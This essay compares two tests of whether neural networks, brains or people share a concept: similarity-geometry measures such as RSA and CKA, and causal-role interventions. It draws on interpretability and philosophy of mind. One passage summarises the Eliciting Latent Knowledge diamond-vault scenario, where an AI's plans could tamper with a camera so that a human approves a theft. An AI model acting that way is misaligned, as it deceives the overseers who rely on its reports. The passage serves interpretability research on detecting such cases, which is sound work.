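# Similarity Geometry and Causal Role as Tests of Whether Two Systems Share a Concept

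## Two senses in which two systems can share a concept

Researchers who compare neural networks with each other, or with brains, often want to know whether two systems share a concept. For example, a program that labels photographs and a child who points at dogs may both have the concept "dog". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that is identifiable across different instances or contexts. One of its examples is "financial institution". The word "bank" sometimes expresses this concept and sometimes means the side of a river, but the concept stays much the same across the sentences that use "bank" to express it. A network may well have concepts in this sense that people have no word for.

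That definition applies to a single system. Two criteria are commonly used to decide whether two systems share a concept. The first is that they arrange the same items in the same pattern of similarity and difference. The second is that each contains a variable that plays the same causal role in producing the system's behavior. Two systems can meet one criterion without meeting the other, so anyone trying to infer what an AI system takes to be true from its internal states needs to know which criterion a given method relies on.

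### A small network, and what one can do to it

A simple network might have only one task, sorting things into animals and vehicles. Its input is a list of measurements: how many legs the thing has, how many wheels, its weight, its temperature, and whether it can leave the ground. These numbers pass through a few layers, each a row of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed rule to the total (replacing negative values with zero, for example), and passes one number on. The last layer has one unit for "animal" and one for "vehicle", and the network's answer is the label of the unit with the larger number. Training adjusts the weights until the answers are right, so the designers know how the network learned without knowing what the units in the middle represent.

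Suppose the middle layer has four units. When the network receives the measurements of a horse, that layer produces four numbers, which are its activation vector for the horse. If we treat these numbers as coordinates, the horse is a point in a four-dimensional space, the cow is probably a nearby point, and the bus is farther away. A layer in a large language model has thousands of units instead of four, but the idea is the same.

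Sometimes one of the four units responds specifically to wheels. Often, though, a single unit responds to several things that seem unrelated, as Barez and colleagues explain. The information about wheels may then lie along a direction in the space, meaning a particular mixture of all four numbers. Researchers therefore need tools that can read and change mixtures as well as single units.

The usual tool for reading is a probe. A researcher collects activation vectors from one layer for a few hundred things, labels each thing by whether it can fly, and trains a second, much smaller model to predict the label from the vector alone. If this probe does well on things it wasn't trained on, such as a sparrow or a glider, then the layer contains information about flight. The probe has to be simple for the result to mean much, and *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) includes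 this restriction as part of what keeps probing from becoming trivial. A powerful enough probe could compute whether something flies from what the vector holds about weight, temperature and the number of legs, and its success would then be evidence about the probe rather than the layer.

To find out what depends on the information, an experimenter has to change it, which is called an intervention. The experimenter runs the network on a sparrow, stops at the middle layer, overwrites part of the activation vector, and lets the remaining layers finish. Suppose training has left the last layer with no weight on flight, because some animals and some vehicles fly. If the experimenter replaces the sparrow's flight component with the cow's, the answer is still "animal", but replacing the wheels component with a truck's may change the answer to "vehicle". The layer did contain information about flight,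 as the probe showed, but nothing in the later layers depended on it.

In a network of realistic size, unchanged behaviour after a removal is weaker evidence that the network wasn't using what was removed. Barez and colleagues warn that the same information may exist in several places, or that another route through the network may preserve the behaviour after the experimenter removes one copy.

### The similarity test and the causal-role test

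We can train a second network on the same task, starting from different random weights and using six units in the middle layer instead of four. Does it have the first network's concept of a vehicle?

Two networks can't be compared unit by unit, because the third unit of one has no counterpart in the other. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) compares vision networks with human brain scans, electrode recordings from macaques and people's judgments of similarity, and the units of these systems do not correspond either. Such systems can instead be compared by whether they agree on which stimuli are relatively similar and which are distinct. For the animals and vehicles, this means measuring the distance between every pair of activation vectors within each network, then comparing the two lists of distances. If horse and cow are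 close in both networks, bus and truck are close in both, and so on for the other pairs, the networks have the same similarity geometry. Representational similarity analysis and centered kernel alignment are two standard ways to score the match.

This is the similarity test. It depends only on the relations among the points, so rotating the whole cloud about its centre leaves every entry in the list unchanged. The experimenter needs recordings from both systems on the same items, but no way to intervene in either, so the test can be used to compare different species. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023), which proposes a common framework for such comparisons, illustrates it with a macaque and a human viewing the same scenes.

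The causal-role test takes a variable from each system, meaning a part of the internal state whose value can vary, and compares what sets its value and what changes when that value changes. Suppose the first network has a variable that increases when wheels are present and pushes the answer towards "vehicle". If the second network has a variable that does the same, the two variables have the same causal role, regardless of where they are in each network or what other information surrounds them.

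Establishing this requires interventions. A common one takes part of a network's internal state from its run on one input and inserts it into its run on another. The transplant can also be made between networks. In *Model Alignment Search*, Grant (2025) asks when two neural systems perform a task in the same way, and investigates by moving activity from each network into the other and observing the resulting behaviour.

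There is a similar distinction in the debate over whether independently trained networks end up alike. Barez and colleagues distinguish strong universality, the claim that the networks' internal representations approach a common form, from weak universality, the claim that networks arrive at the same algorithms or recurring patterns of computation even where they encode them differently. Weak universality could hold without strong universality.

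Two people can share a concept by the similarity test but not by the causal role test. Suppose Ines and Tom each sort eight foods into two groups. Both put truffles, oysters, saffron and old cheese in one group, and rice, oats, potatoes and white bread in the other. They also give matching answers when asked how alike any two of the foods are, so they pass the similarity test. But Ines sorts by how strong the foods taste, and Tom sorts by price. If both came to believe that truffles now cost as little as potatoes, Tom would move truffles to the other group and Ines would not. A heavy cold would disrupt Ines's sorting without affecting Tom's.

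The similarity test seems to have gone wrong here only because the foods were poorly chosen. If they had included garlic, which is strong and cheap, Ines and Tom would have disagreed without anyone having to interfere with either of them. A verdict of "same geometry" therefore always holds relative to a set of items. Choosing better items only partly fixes the test, because to think of garlic, the experimenter must already suspect that taste and price need to be separated.

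The tests can also disagree in the opposite direction. Ruth sorts by price exactly as Tom does, and the same false news about truffles would change her sorting in the same way. But she also remembers, as a cook would, where each food comes from and when it is in season, and she judges similarity mostly by this. When asked to rate likeness, she pairs oysters with potatoes because she buys both from the same stretch of coast. Her similarity geometry looks little like Tom's, although the variable that determines how they sort each food has the same causal role in both of them.

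Two concepts can also be similar in meaning but differ in function within a single network. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) gives the example of stripes on a zebra and stripes on a boarfish, which are close in meaning but might play very different roles in a model that tells the animals apart.

### Present, similarly arranged, used

The word "represents" tends to blur these distinctions. In *Representation with a capital ‘R’*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle criticize neuroscience and AI research for applying it both to information that a system merely encodes and to information that the system uses. They propose a capital R for the second case. When comparing two systems, we need to distinguish three claims: that information is present in a system, that two systems arrange it alike, and that a system uses it.

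In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024) use a thought experiment to distinguish the presence of information from its use. A person looks at apples and decides whether to eat each one, while an experimenter records brain activity and searches for the response that represents ripeness. Activity in one region contributes to the decision. Some of that activity spreads to a region that plays no part in processing ripeness, where a probe could still detect it. Activity in areas that monitor the person's behaviour also varies with ripeness, because the person eats the ripe apples. All of these responses carry information about ripeness, but only the first contributes to the decision. "Use implies causality," they write, so the way to identify that response is to alter each one and see whether the decision changes.

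Even claiming that a system contains some information requires care about what that information is. If every ripe apple in the experiment is red and every unripe one is green, a response to colour will look like a response to ripeness. Pohl and colleagues recommend including a variety that can be green when ripe.

If a system uses a piece of information, that information must be present in it. Beyond that, claims about presence and claims about use imply very little about each other. The two animal-and-vehicle networks could represent flight in the same way, with birds and aeroplanes grouped to one side, without this affecting either network's output. *Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?* raises the general concern that a similarity measure meant to capture all the information available in a representation may have little to do with the information the rest of the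 network uses.

The causal-role test requires a concept to have the same effects in both systems as well as the same causes, so it isn't enough that both systems use it. Suppose a second network takes the same measurements as the network that sorts animals from vehicles, but sets the toll for a bridge. Both networks use the number of wheels, but raising that value produces a higher toll in one and the answer "vehicle" in the other.

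Knowing that a concept is present in a model's activations can be useful even without knowing whether the model uses it. Barez and colleagues, who are otherwise strict about what probes can prove, accept that a safety filter needs only to detect warning signs in the activations, and can do so without explaining how the model computes anything. But a successful probe does not prove that the model relies on the information the probe detects.

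### Finding the diamond

Ontology identification is the problem of finding which parts of an AI system's internal model correspond to the things people talk about. An ontology here is the set of objects and properties a model uses to describe the world. The article *ontology identification*, in the online encyclopedia Arbital, introduces the problem through an imagined agent whose goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Even though "diamond" can be defined simply as carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms, there is no general rule for taking an arbitrary program that successfully predicts what a webcam will show and translating its internals into a statement about diamonds.

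A match might also fail later, when the agent's model changes. Suppose the programmers tie the word to carbon atoms while the agent's model treats atoms as basic, and the agent then discovers nuclear physics. Its new model has nuclei with six protons where the old one had carbon atoms, so the definition no longer refers to anything in it.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each plan it might carry out, and a person approves the plans whose predicted videos look good. Some plans end with a thief swapping the diamond for a fake, or with a false picture in front of the camera. The video still looks good in these cases, so the person would like to know what the system's own model implies about the diamond.

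The person thinks in terms of one variable, the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The AI system may instead have a separate variable for what is at each point in space, in which case the person's variable is a simple function of a great many of the system's. ARC describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

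Suppose a researcher has narrowed the search to two candidates. One, perhaps computed from many smaller variables, is high when the diamond is in the vault. The other is high when the camera will show a diamond. As long as nobody tampers with the camera, the two rise and fall together and both separate scenes as the person would, so the similarity test can't distinguish them. Adding scenes with tampering could make the test favor the wrong candidate. If the person judges similarity by watching the videos, they will group a convincing fake with the real diamond, and the candidate that tracks the camera will fit those judgments best.

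The causal-role test can favour the vault candidate. A person's variable for where the diamond is changes when the diamond is moved or when there are signs of a theft. That variable then affects what the person expects about much besides the picture, such as whether the pedestal is lighter and whether the robber has something to sell. A researcher could set the vault candidate to "gone", leave the camera candidate alone, and check whether the system's expectations about the pedestal and the robber change to match.

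This still requires a decision about which causes and effects belong to the concept. For example, the Arbital article considers tying the word "diamond" to whatever in a model represents "the causes of pictures of diamonds", but those causes can include a photograph of a diamond taped over the camera lens.

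## Similarity geometry as the test of a shared concept

The similarity test grew out of the question of how something in a person's head represents a square they are looking at. Nobody expects to find anything square in the brain, although the usual explanation was long that a representation resembles the thing it represents. In 1970 the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman proposed that the relations among representations should match the relations among the things represented. They argued that the representation of a square need not be square, but should be more closely related to the representation of a rectangle than to that of a green flash or the taste of a persimmon. This kind of match is called a second-order isomorphism, where an isomorphism is a pairing of two sets that preserves their structure.

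Shepard and Chipman compared a mind with the world, but the same comparison works between two minds, or between a brain and a network. *The topology of representational geometry* describes how neuroscientists now compare similarity geometries.

### A theory of meaning and an objection to it

The philosopher Paul Churchland's theory of meaning, which its critics named state-space semantics, builds on a similar idea. In this theory, a concept is a position in a network's activation space, and two concepts are alike in meaning to the extent that their positions are close. Laakso and Cottrell (1998) point out in *How Can I Know What You Think?* that this would explain why people largely agree about which things are alike, why they identify a word faster just after seeing a related one, and why some members of a category seem more typical than others.

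In 1992 the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore asked how the theory could compare concepts between people. If two concepts are similar when they occupy similar positions in the same space, we need to know when two people have the same space. Presumably they do when its dimensions mean the same thing to both of them. But then the theory needs an account of sameness of meaning, which is what it was supposed to provide. The spaces of two networks may not even have the same number of dimensions.

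Laakso and Cottrell replied that two points in different spaces represent the same thing if they stand in the same distance relations to the other points in their own spaces. We can compare these relations without knowing what any dimension means, so we don't have to match the dimensions of one space to those of the other.

Laakso and Cottrell tested this on colour, using measurements of the light from 627 colour samples at a series of wavelengths. They trained small networks to sort the samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Different networks received the samples in different formats, which Laakso and Cottrell likened to species with different sense organs. Some got the measurements as decimals, some in binary, and some with each measurement spread over five input units. The rest got only a three-digit serial number for each sample, which still carried some information because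 the file listed the samples by colour. They then computed the distance between every pair of activation vectors in each network's hidden layer and correlated these distances across networks.

Networks that shared an input format but started from different random weights had correlations above 0.87. When Laakso and Cottrell varied the number of hidden units from three to ten, the average correlation between networks of different sizes was 0.934, which is a good answer to the worry about spaces with different numbers of dimensions. Distances in the hidden layer correlated with distances among the decimal inputs at only 0.232 on average, so the networks weren't simply copying their inputs.

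The evidence about different "species" is weaker. Networks trained on the decimal, binary and spread-out formats had similar geometries, with correlations above 0.8, but those formats were already fairly similar as inputs. Serial numbers had almost nothing in common with these formats, so they were a harder test. In the experiment that varied network size, the correlation between networks trained on serial numbers and networks trained on measurements was about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell thought the most likely reason was reduced training. Even so, these networks had learned to sort the same samples into the same five groups with only weakly similar geometries.

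Churchland adopted this work as his answer to Fodor and Lepore, who replied in *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (1999) that he was now solving a different problem. The dimensions of a neural space are neurons, while those of a semantic space are properties, such as hardness or weight, by which a thinker tells things apart. Matching brain states across brains of different sizes gives us no reason, by itself, to think that the matched states are about the same things. Fodor and Lepore imagine someone whose concept of a rock depends only on hardness, colour and weight, and someone else who agrees on all three but also has a dimension for animacy and thinks rocks are livelier than turtles. It seems wrong to say that the two have similar concepts of a rock.

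I think a defender can handle this example, because the comparison covers the whole table of distances.

A person who thinks rocks are lively will place them nearer to animals and further from bricks than someone who doesn't, so the two people's similarity geometries won't match even if they agree on a few other dimensions.

Their complaint about similarity itself is harder to answer. Any two things are similar in some respect, and a small difference in overall resemblance can matter a great deal. A landscape with a hungry tiger in it looks much like the same landscape without one. Similarly, two tables of distances could correlate at 0.95 and still differ on the distinction that matters most to one of the systems. No general rule sets how high the correlation has to be before two systems share a concept.

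### How the measures work

Laakso and Cottrell's procedure is now widely used under the name representational similarity analysis (RSA). Kieval (2022), in *Mapping representational mechanisms with deep neural networks*, traces RSA back to them and notes that the 2008 paper proposing it to neuroscientists cites them as an inspiration.

To run RSA on two systems, a researcher measures the dissimilarity of every pair of activation vectors within each, as with the animal-and-vehicle networks, and puts the results for n items in a table with n rows and n columns. The table is symmetric, so only the n(n − 1)/2 entries below the diagonal matter. The researcher writes those entries out as a list for each system and correlates the two lists:

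RSA(X, Y) = corr(v(D_X), v(D_Y))

Here X and Y are the two systems' activations, with one row per item and one column per unit. D_X and D_Y are the tables of dissimilarities, and v turns a table into a list. The correlation is often Spearman's, which uses only the rank order of the entries.

Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013) argue in *Representational geometry* that the geometry such a table captures "defines the nature of the representation". In one of their examples, brain scans of people looking at colours carry enough information to identify the colour from activity in either V1, an early visual area, or V4, a later one. A probe for colour would therefore succeed in both areas. But the arrangement of the colours matches the way people perceive them only in V4, which the similarity test would show but the probe would not.

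Researchers using RSA make choices that can change the result. Kieval describes a study of the inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects. The table shows a clear division between faces and bodies when it is based on the most responsive small blocks of tissue, but the division almost disappears when 10,000 blocks are used.

Another common measure starts from dot products instead of distances. The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates, and for vectors of equal length it is larger when they point in more similar directions. Suppose a layer has two units and represents a cat as (1, 0), a dog as (0.8, 0.6) and a car as (0, 1). The dot product is 0.8 for cat and dog, 0 for cat and car, and 0.6 for dog and car. Rotating all three vectors by 90 degrees moves the cat to (0, 1), the dog to (−0.6, 0.8) and the car to (−1, 0), but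 does not change the dot products.

This holds for every orthogonal transformation. Such a transformation multiplies X by a matrix Q for which QQᵀ is the identity matrix I, and the table of dot products is K = XXᵀ, so:

(XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ

‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² = Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ

The first line shows that the dot products stay the same. The second shows that distances depend only on the dot products, so the distances stay the same too.

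Rotation can change the output of a probe that reads particular coordinates. Suppose a probe classifies an item as an animal whenever its first coordinate is above 0.5. Before the rotation, it classifies the cat and the dog as animals, but not the car. After the rotation, their first coordinates are 0, −0.6 and −1, so it classifies none of them as animals.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares two tables of dot products. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it as a way to compare networks, and The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* calls the linear version the de facto standard in machine learning. The researcher subtracts each unit's average from its column, computes K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ, multiplies the two tables entry by entry, and adds up the products. Dividing by the overall size of each table puts the score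 between 0 and 1:

CKA(X, Y) = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

The double bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. As *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains, the score is the cosine of the angle between the two centred tables, each treated as one long vector. The right-hand version gives the same number by comparing every unit in one network with every unit in the other, which is quicker to compute when there are many items and few units.

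Procrustes distance works on the points directly. It rotates or reflects one cloud of points until it lies as close as possible to the other, then measures the gap that remains:

d(X, Y) = min over Q of ‖XQ − Y‖ = √(‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖\*)

The starred term is the sum of the singular values of XᵀY, which are the factors by which that matrix stretches space along its main axes. In the rotated example, the distance is 0 because turning one point cloud back by 90 degrees makes it coincide with the other.

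The measures respond differently to a stretch. If we double only the second coordinate, the cat stays at (1, 0), the dog moves to (0.8, 1.2) and the car moves to (0, 2). The dog, which was nearer to the cat, is now nearer to the car. RSA with Euclidean distances and Spearman's correlation gives 0.5, while linear CKA gives 0.98. CKA gives most weight to the directions in which the points vary most, so it can be high even when an item's nearest neighbour has changed. Three points are far too few for a real study, but the same thing can happen with more.

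| Measure | Ignores rotation and reflection? | Ignores uniform scaling? | Ignores a shift of all the points? | Ignores every invertible linear map? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA with Euclidean distance | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| RSA with correlation across units | No | Yes | Only an equal shift in every unit | No |
| Linear CKA | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Procrustes distance | Yes | Only if we first give both clouds the same size | Only if we first centre both clouds | No |
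| Canonical correlation analysis | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Canonical correlation analysis, in the last row, is an older method that finds the weighted sums of units in each network that correlate best with each other. An invertible linear map, in the last column, can stretch and skew the space as well as rotate it, but can't flatten any direction.

The second row may be surprising, since correlation across units is a popular choice in RSA. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, point out that the transformations that leave an RSA score unchanged depend on the similarity function it uses. Correlation subtracts each activation vector's average across units, and a rotation can change that average. In the example, the cat (1, 0) and the car (0, 1) have a correlation of −1. After the rotation they become (0, 1) and (−1, 0), with a correlation of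 +1. A layer with two units is an extreme case, but it shows that an RSA score doesn't necessarily measure similarity geometry in the strict sense.

### Why ignoring rotation can be a virtue

Supporters of the similarity test take the fixed probe's failure as an argument for measures that ignore rotation, although it may look like an argument against them. The probe failed because it was tied to the first coordinate. If we rotate the probe along with the points, it uses the second coordinate and again accepts the cat and the dog. A network's next layer can be adjusted in the same way. If that layer multiplies the activations by a matrix of weights W, then replacing W with QᵀW cancels the rotation, since XQQᵀW = XW. The two networks would then compute the same thing from differently oriented activations.

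Ramidi and Scharp (2026) observe in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* that two runs of the same algorithm on the same data will give the word "cat" vectors that point in different directions, because each run starts from random numbers. They conclude that the information about an item lies in its relations to all the other items. If sharing a concept required the directions to match, the two runs would have no concepts in common, which is hard to believe.

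The argument from the next layer seems to justify ignoring stretches as well, because if the activations undergo any invertible linear map A, the next layer can cancel it by using A⁻¹W. Kornblith and colleagues give several reasons not to ignore them. One is that with few items and many units, a measure that ignores every invertible linear map can't distinguish between representations at all. With three items, for example, a shift and a linear map can turn any triangle into any other, so such a measure would give every pair of triangles a perfect score. More generally, they prove that the measure gives the same result for all representations of full rank once a layer has at least as many units as there are items.

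They also argue that stretching a network's activations affects training in a way that rotating them doesn't. Gradient descent, the usual training method, learns fastest along the directions in which its inputs vary most, so stretching the activations changes what the network learns. If the starting weights are random and favour no direction, a fixed rotation doesn't change which training paths are likely. Networks trained from different starting points also tend to have similar directions of greatest variation, so the distances between items are similar too. A measure that ignored stretches would discard this similarity.

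Kornblith and colleagues found that CKA could match the corresponding layers of networks trained from different starting weights, including networks of different widths, where earlier measures failed. They also found that networks trained on different datasets had similar early layers but not similar later ones. If concepts such as "dog" depend mainly on later layers, then two networks with the same architecture may not share those concepts when they are trained on different data.

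Rotation isn't always harmless. Klabunde and colleagues mention word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words) in which each coordinate has a fixed meaning, such as a scale from "bright" to "dark". Rotating these would destroy the meanings that their users rely on. A next layer could in principle adjust to a rotation, but a finished network has fixed weights, so rotating only its activations could change its answers, just as it changed the probe's. Ignoring rotation therefore makes sense for comparing two systems that each have their own later layers, but it doesn't justify moving a probe from one system to the other without first aligning them. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues also warn that RSA scores can lead to wrong conclusions about how a system works.

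### Do separately trained systems converge?

The case for the similarity test would be stronger if systems with very different training arrived at similar geometries. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that they do, and called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They reported that as vision models and language models get larger, the two kinds of model represent the distances between items in increasingly similar ways, and suggested that the models are approaching a shared statistical model of reality.

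Ramidi and Scharp defend a related claim, the Representational Alignment Hypothesis, which says that separately trained representations of text, images, sound and brain activity share an underlying geometry. Some of the most interesting evidence they review comes from matching items without labels. Schnaus and colleagues took vectors from a vision model and a language model, with no information about which image went with which word, and searched for the pairing that made the two patterns of similarity agree best. Ten categories allow about 3.6 million pairings, few enough to check them all, and the best pairing was correct for up to 100% of the categories. They also built an image classifier that never saw a labelled example and got 51.1% of images right on CIFAR-10, a standard set of pictures of ten kinds of object, where guessing would get 10%.

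That result is striking because the method could use only the relations among the items to match words with pictures, but it still put almost half of the images in the wrong category. In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues showed that something similar is possible between text models. They trained a translator to convert one model's embeddings into another's without any examples of the same text embedded by both models.

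A few labels can greatly help a system match words to images. In a study by Aho and colleagues, a simulated learner that knew some word-image pairs had to match two new words to two new images, using only their similarities to the pairs it knew. It was right about 80% of the time with 21 known concepts and about 90% with 83, where chance is 50%. It did better when it acquired concepts in roughly the order that children do.

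Comparisons with people have given more mixed results. Du and colleagues analysed 4.7 million judgments, covering 1,854 objects, about which of three objects was the odd one out. The geometry they derived from two AI models' choices agreed well with the geometry they derived from people's. A study by He and colleagues compared word embeddings with the brain activity of people listening to stories. The average correlation was only 0.057 for a model that ignores context and 0.086 for one that uses it, and even the larger figure corresponds to less than 1% of the variation. Brain recordings of this kind are noisy, so a low correlation doesn't rule out a shared geometry, but it is weak evidence for one.

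Some high scores may also be artefacts. Klabunde and colleagues note that the standard way of computing CKA needs a correction for bias, especially when there are fewer items than units. Without it, two very wide layers filled with unrelated random numbers would have a CKA close to 1. Random high-dimensional vectors are almost perpendicular and almost equal in length, so both layers' tables of dot products would have large, nearly equal numbers on the diagonal and relatively tiny ones elsewhere. Larger models usually have wider layers, so their uncorrected scores could be higher even if their representations were no more alike.

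Ramidi and Scharp also count a simple linear map from one set of embeddings to another as evidence of a shared geometry. How strong this evidence is depends on the kind of map. A rotation preserves every distance, but other linear maps can change which items are close together. The stretch in the earlier example was linear, and it left the dog closer to the car than to the cat. A good fit by rotation is therefore much better evidence of shared geometry than a good fit by an unrestricted linear map.

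They do not think convergence shows that the models are uncovering a fundamental level of reality, which is how they read the Platonic hypothesis. The common structure might instead come from the methods that produce embeddings, the way human brains process information, or the particular environment people live in on Earth. Language models learn from what people write, and vision models learn mostly from pictures people chose to take. The source of the common structure may not matter to whether a model shares our concepts. But the evidence so far gives little reason to expect the same agreement from a system that learned from something other than human records.

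### Which point is which?

Most of these comparisons rely on labels. To compute RSA, CKA or Procrustes distance, a researcher has to know that the first row in each table is the cat and the second is the dog. Laakso and Cottrell state this assumption and label each point by the stimulus that produced it. This is not much of a problem for an experimenter, but it is more serious for a theory on which a point's place in the geometry gives it its meaning, because the geometry alone should then determine which point is which.

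Similarity geometry sometimes can't determine which experience is which. Suppose someone's experiences of red, yellow, green and blue lie at the corners of a square, in that order. Neighbouring colours are 1 unit apart, and opposite colours are about 1.41 units apart. If we swap red and green and leave yellow and blue where they are, every distance stays the same, so we could not tell from the distances alone which corner was red.

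Philosophers know a version of this problem as the inverted spectrum. In it, a person sees ripe tomatoes the way you see grass, and grass the way you see ripe tomatoes. They learned the word "red" from tomatoes, so they use it as you do, and they agree with you about which colours are alike. If colours were arranged in a perfect square, your similarity geometry and theirs would be identical, and labelling the points by stimulus would not reveal the difference. Laakso and Cottrell partly concede this, since they suggest that we may be unable to compare experiences even though we can compare neural representations. A more determined defender of the similarity test could say that an experience of red consists only of its relations to other experiences, in which case your experiences and the other person's would not differ.

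A structure has a symmetry if its points can be rearranged without changing the distances between them. No method that uses only those distances can tell the original arrangement from the rearranged one, whether or not the points represent experiences. The simplest case is a pair of points, since swapping them always leaves the distance between them unchanged. A model's representations of "true" and "false" may come close to this case.

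The usual reply is that real structures are rarely symmetric. In the cat, dog and car example, the distances are about 0.63 between cat and dog, 0.89 between dog and car, and 1.41 between cat and car. If someone erased the labels, we could restore them from these distances. The dog is the point where the two shorter sides meet, the cat is at the other end of the shortest side, and the car is the remaining point. Human colour space also seems to be asymmetric. The most vivid yellow is much lighter than the most vivid blue, so swapping them would change their distances from white and black.

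Gromov–Wasserstein matching is a method for finding such a correspondence when there are too many points to do it by eye. It takes two tables of distances, D and D′, and looks for a matching T that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Tᵢₖ Tⱼₗ

The number Tᵢₖ is the share of item i in one system that the method assigns to item k in the other. If the method matches i with k and j with l, it adds a penalty when the distance between i and j isn't close to the distance between k and l. The search uses no labels, so a researcher can check afterwards whether it matched red with red. Schnaus and colleagues solved a closely related problem in which each item must have exactly one partner.

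In 2024, Genji Kawakita and colleagues applied Gromov–Wasserstein matching to similarity judgments of 93 colours. Judgments from people with typical colour vision matched those from the language model GPT-4 well, and those from GPT-3.5 less well. This suggests that the structure of human colour similarity is lopsided enough to identify many colours from their relations alone. The match doesn't show that GPT-4 arrived at this structure independently, since it learned from a great deal of human writing about colour.

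How much asymmetry is needed depends on how precise the measurements are. If red is 0.9 units from yellow and green is 1 unit from yellow, swapping red and green changes the distance to yellow by only 0.1, and a measurement error of that size could hide the difference. Adding more items often helps, because a rearrangement then has to preserve more distances, but the result still depends on which items the researcher includes.

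Even a unique match establishes only which point in one system corresponds to which point in another. Unless we already know what the points in one system mean, we still don't know what either set is about. Fodor and Lepore pressed Churchland on a similar question, since a position in a space of properties can't explain what the properties themselves mean. As they read him, he came to explain this through causal relations with the world, so that a dimension represents redness because red things affect it. They asked why, if causes can give that dimension its meaning, the concept of a dog shouldn't get its meaning from dogs in the same way, whatever its position in the space.

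## Causal role as the test of a shared concept

Functional-role accounts of content offer an answer to Fodor and Lepore's question about dogs that doesn't involve similarity. On these accounts, an internal state gets its meaning from its role in a larger system, that is, from what normally causes it and what it causes. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, find versions of this idea in the work of Robert Cummins, Ned Block, Fred Dretske, Karen Neander and Nicholas Shea. On some versions, a state's meaning consists entirely of its role, but the causal-role test requires only that the role determine much of the meaning.

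Their main example is a matching game that psychologists have used with children and chimpanzees. In one version, the player sees two shapes and two faces, and has to say whether the relation within the first pair is the same as the relation within the second. The answer is yes if both pairs match or if both pairs differ. An obvious algorithm computes a variable S, which is 1 if the shapes match and 0 if they don't, and a variable F, defined the same way for the faces. It answers yes if S and F are equal.

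S and F each have only two values, so they have the same similarity geometry, two points with a gap between them. F is about faces because changing the faces changes F and changing the shapes doesn't. F's causes also distinguish its two values from each other, which the distance between two points cannot do.

Geiger, Harding and Icard say that a variable represents something when it carries information about that thing, the system uses the information for its task, and the variable can be wrong. F meets all three conditions. If both faces are smiling and an experimenter forces F to 0, the answer is wrong, and the natural explanation is that the system now represents the faces as different. If a network implements this algorithm, some part of it plays F's causal role, and on a functional-role account that part represents what F represents.

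The condition about error is hard to apply because whether a network has made an error depends on which algorithm we use to describe it. Suppose a network follows the algorithm except that it treats one particular pair of different faces as a match. Under that algorithm, the network misrepresents the pair. But a more complicated algorithm that includes the exception describes the network perfectly, and under it the network makes no error. To call the match an error, we need some reason to prefer the simpler algorithm even though it fits slightly worse. Perhaps a larger system treats the answer as a mistake and corrects it, or perhaps simpler algorithms generally predict better. The choice of algorithm also affects comparisons between networks. Two networks that make mistakes on different pairs of faces share a variable under the simple algorithm, but don't quite share one under the algorithms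 that describe each network exactly.

The best reason to care about causal roles is probably that they help us predict behavior. If a child plays the game by the simple algorithm, we can replace the faces with arrows pointing up or down and expect the child to still play correctly, as long as they can tell up from down. A table of distances between faces doesn't support that prediction by itself. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite work by Huang and colleagues in which locating causal variables helped to predict how a model would behave on altered versions of a task, such as a question about prices in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

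Prince and colleagues make a similar case from neuroscience. Researchers can tell from the activity of face-selective neurons whether a person is looking at a chair or a house, but this activity may contribute nothing to recognising either. To show how much a good match can leave undetermined, they used a layer of the image classifier AlexNet to predict the average response of one person's fusiform face area, a region that responds strongly to faces. They fitted the prediction twice, once with ordinary weights on the units and once with weights that could not be negative and were mostly zero. Both versions predicted the responses to 1,000 new images about equally well.

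They then silenced the 1% of units with the largest weights in each version and measured how much AlexNet's accuracy fell on each of 1,000 categories. The two patterns of damage correlated at only 0.149. With the sparse, positive weights, the worst-hit categories included trombones and balance beams, whose pictures often include faces. With the ordinary weights, they included container ships and poles. Prince and colleagues damaged AlexNet and not a brain, so the result doesn't establish which version is right about the person. It does show that two models can predict the same recordings equally well while differing greatly in which units they imply matter for recognizing which categories.

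### Swapping a value

Silencing a unit can show that the output depends on it, and measuring its contribution can show how much, but neither is enough to show what the unit stands for. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that adds 3, 4, 5 and 2, with one unit computing 3 + 4 and another computing 5 + 2. The two units depend on different inputs, but both have the value 7 and add 7 to the total, so a method that gives each unit a single score for its contribution can't distinguish them.

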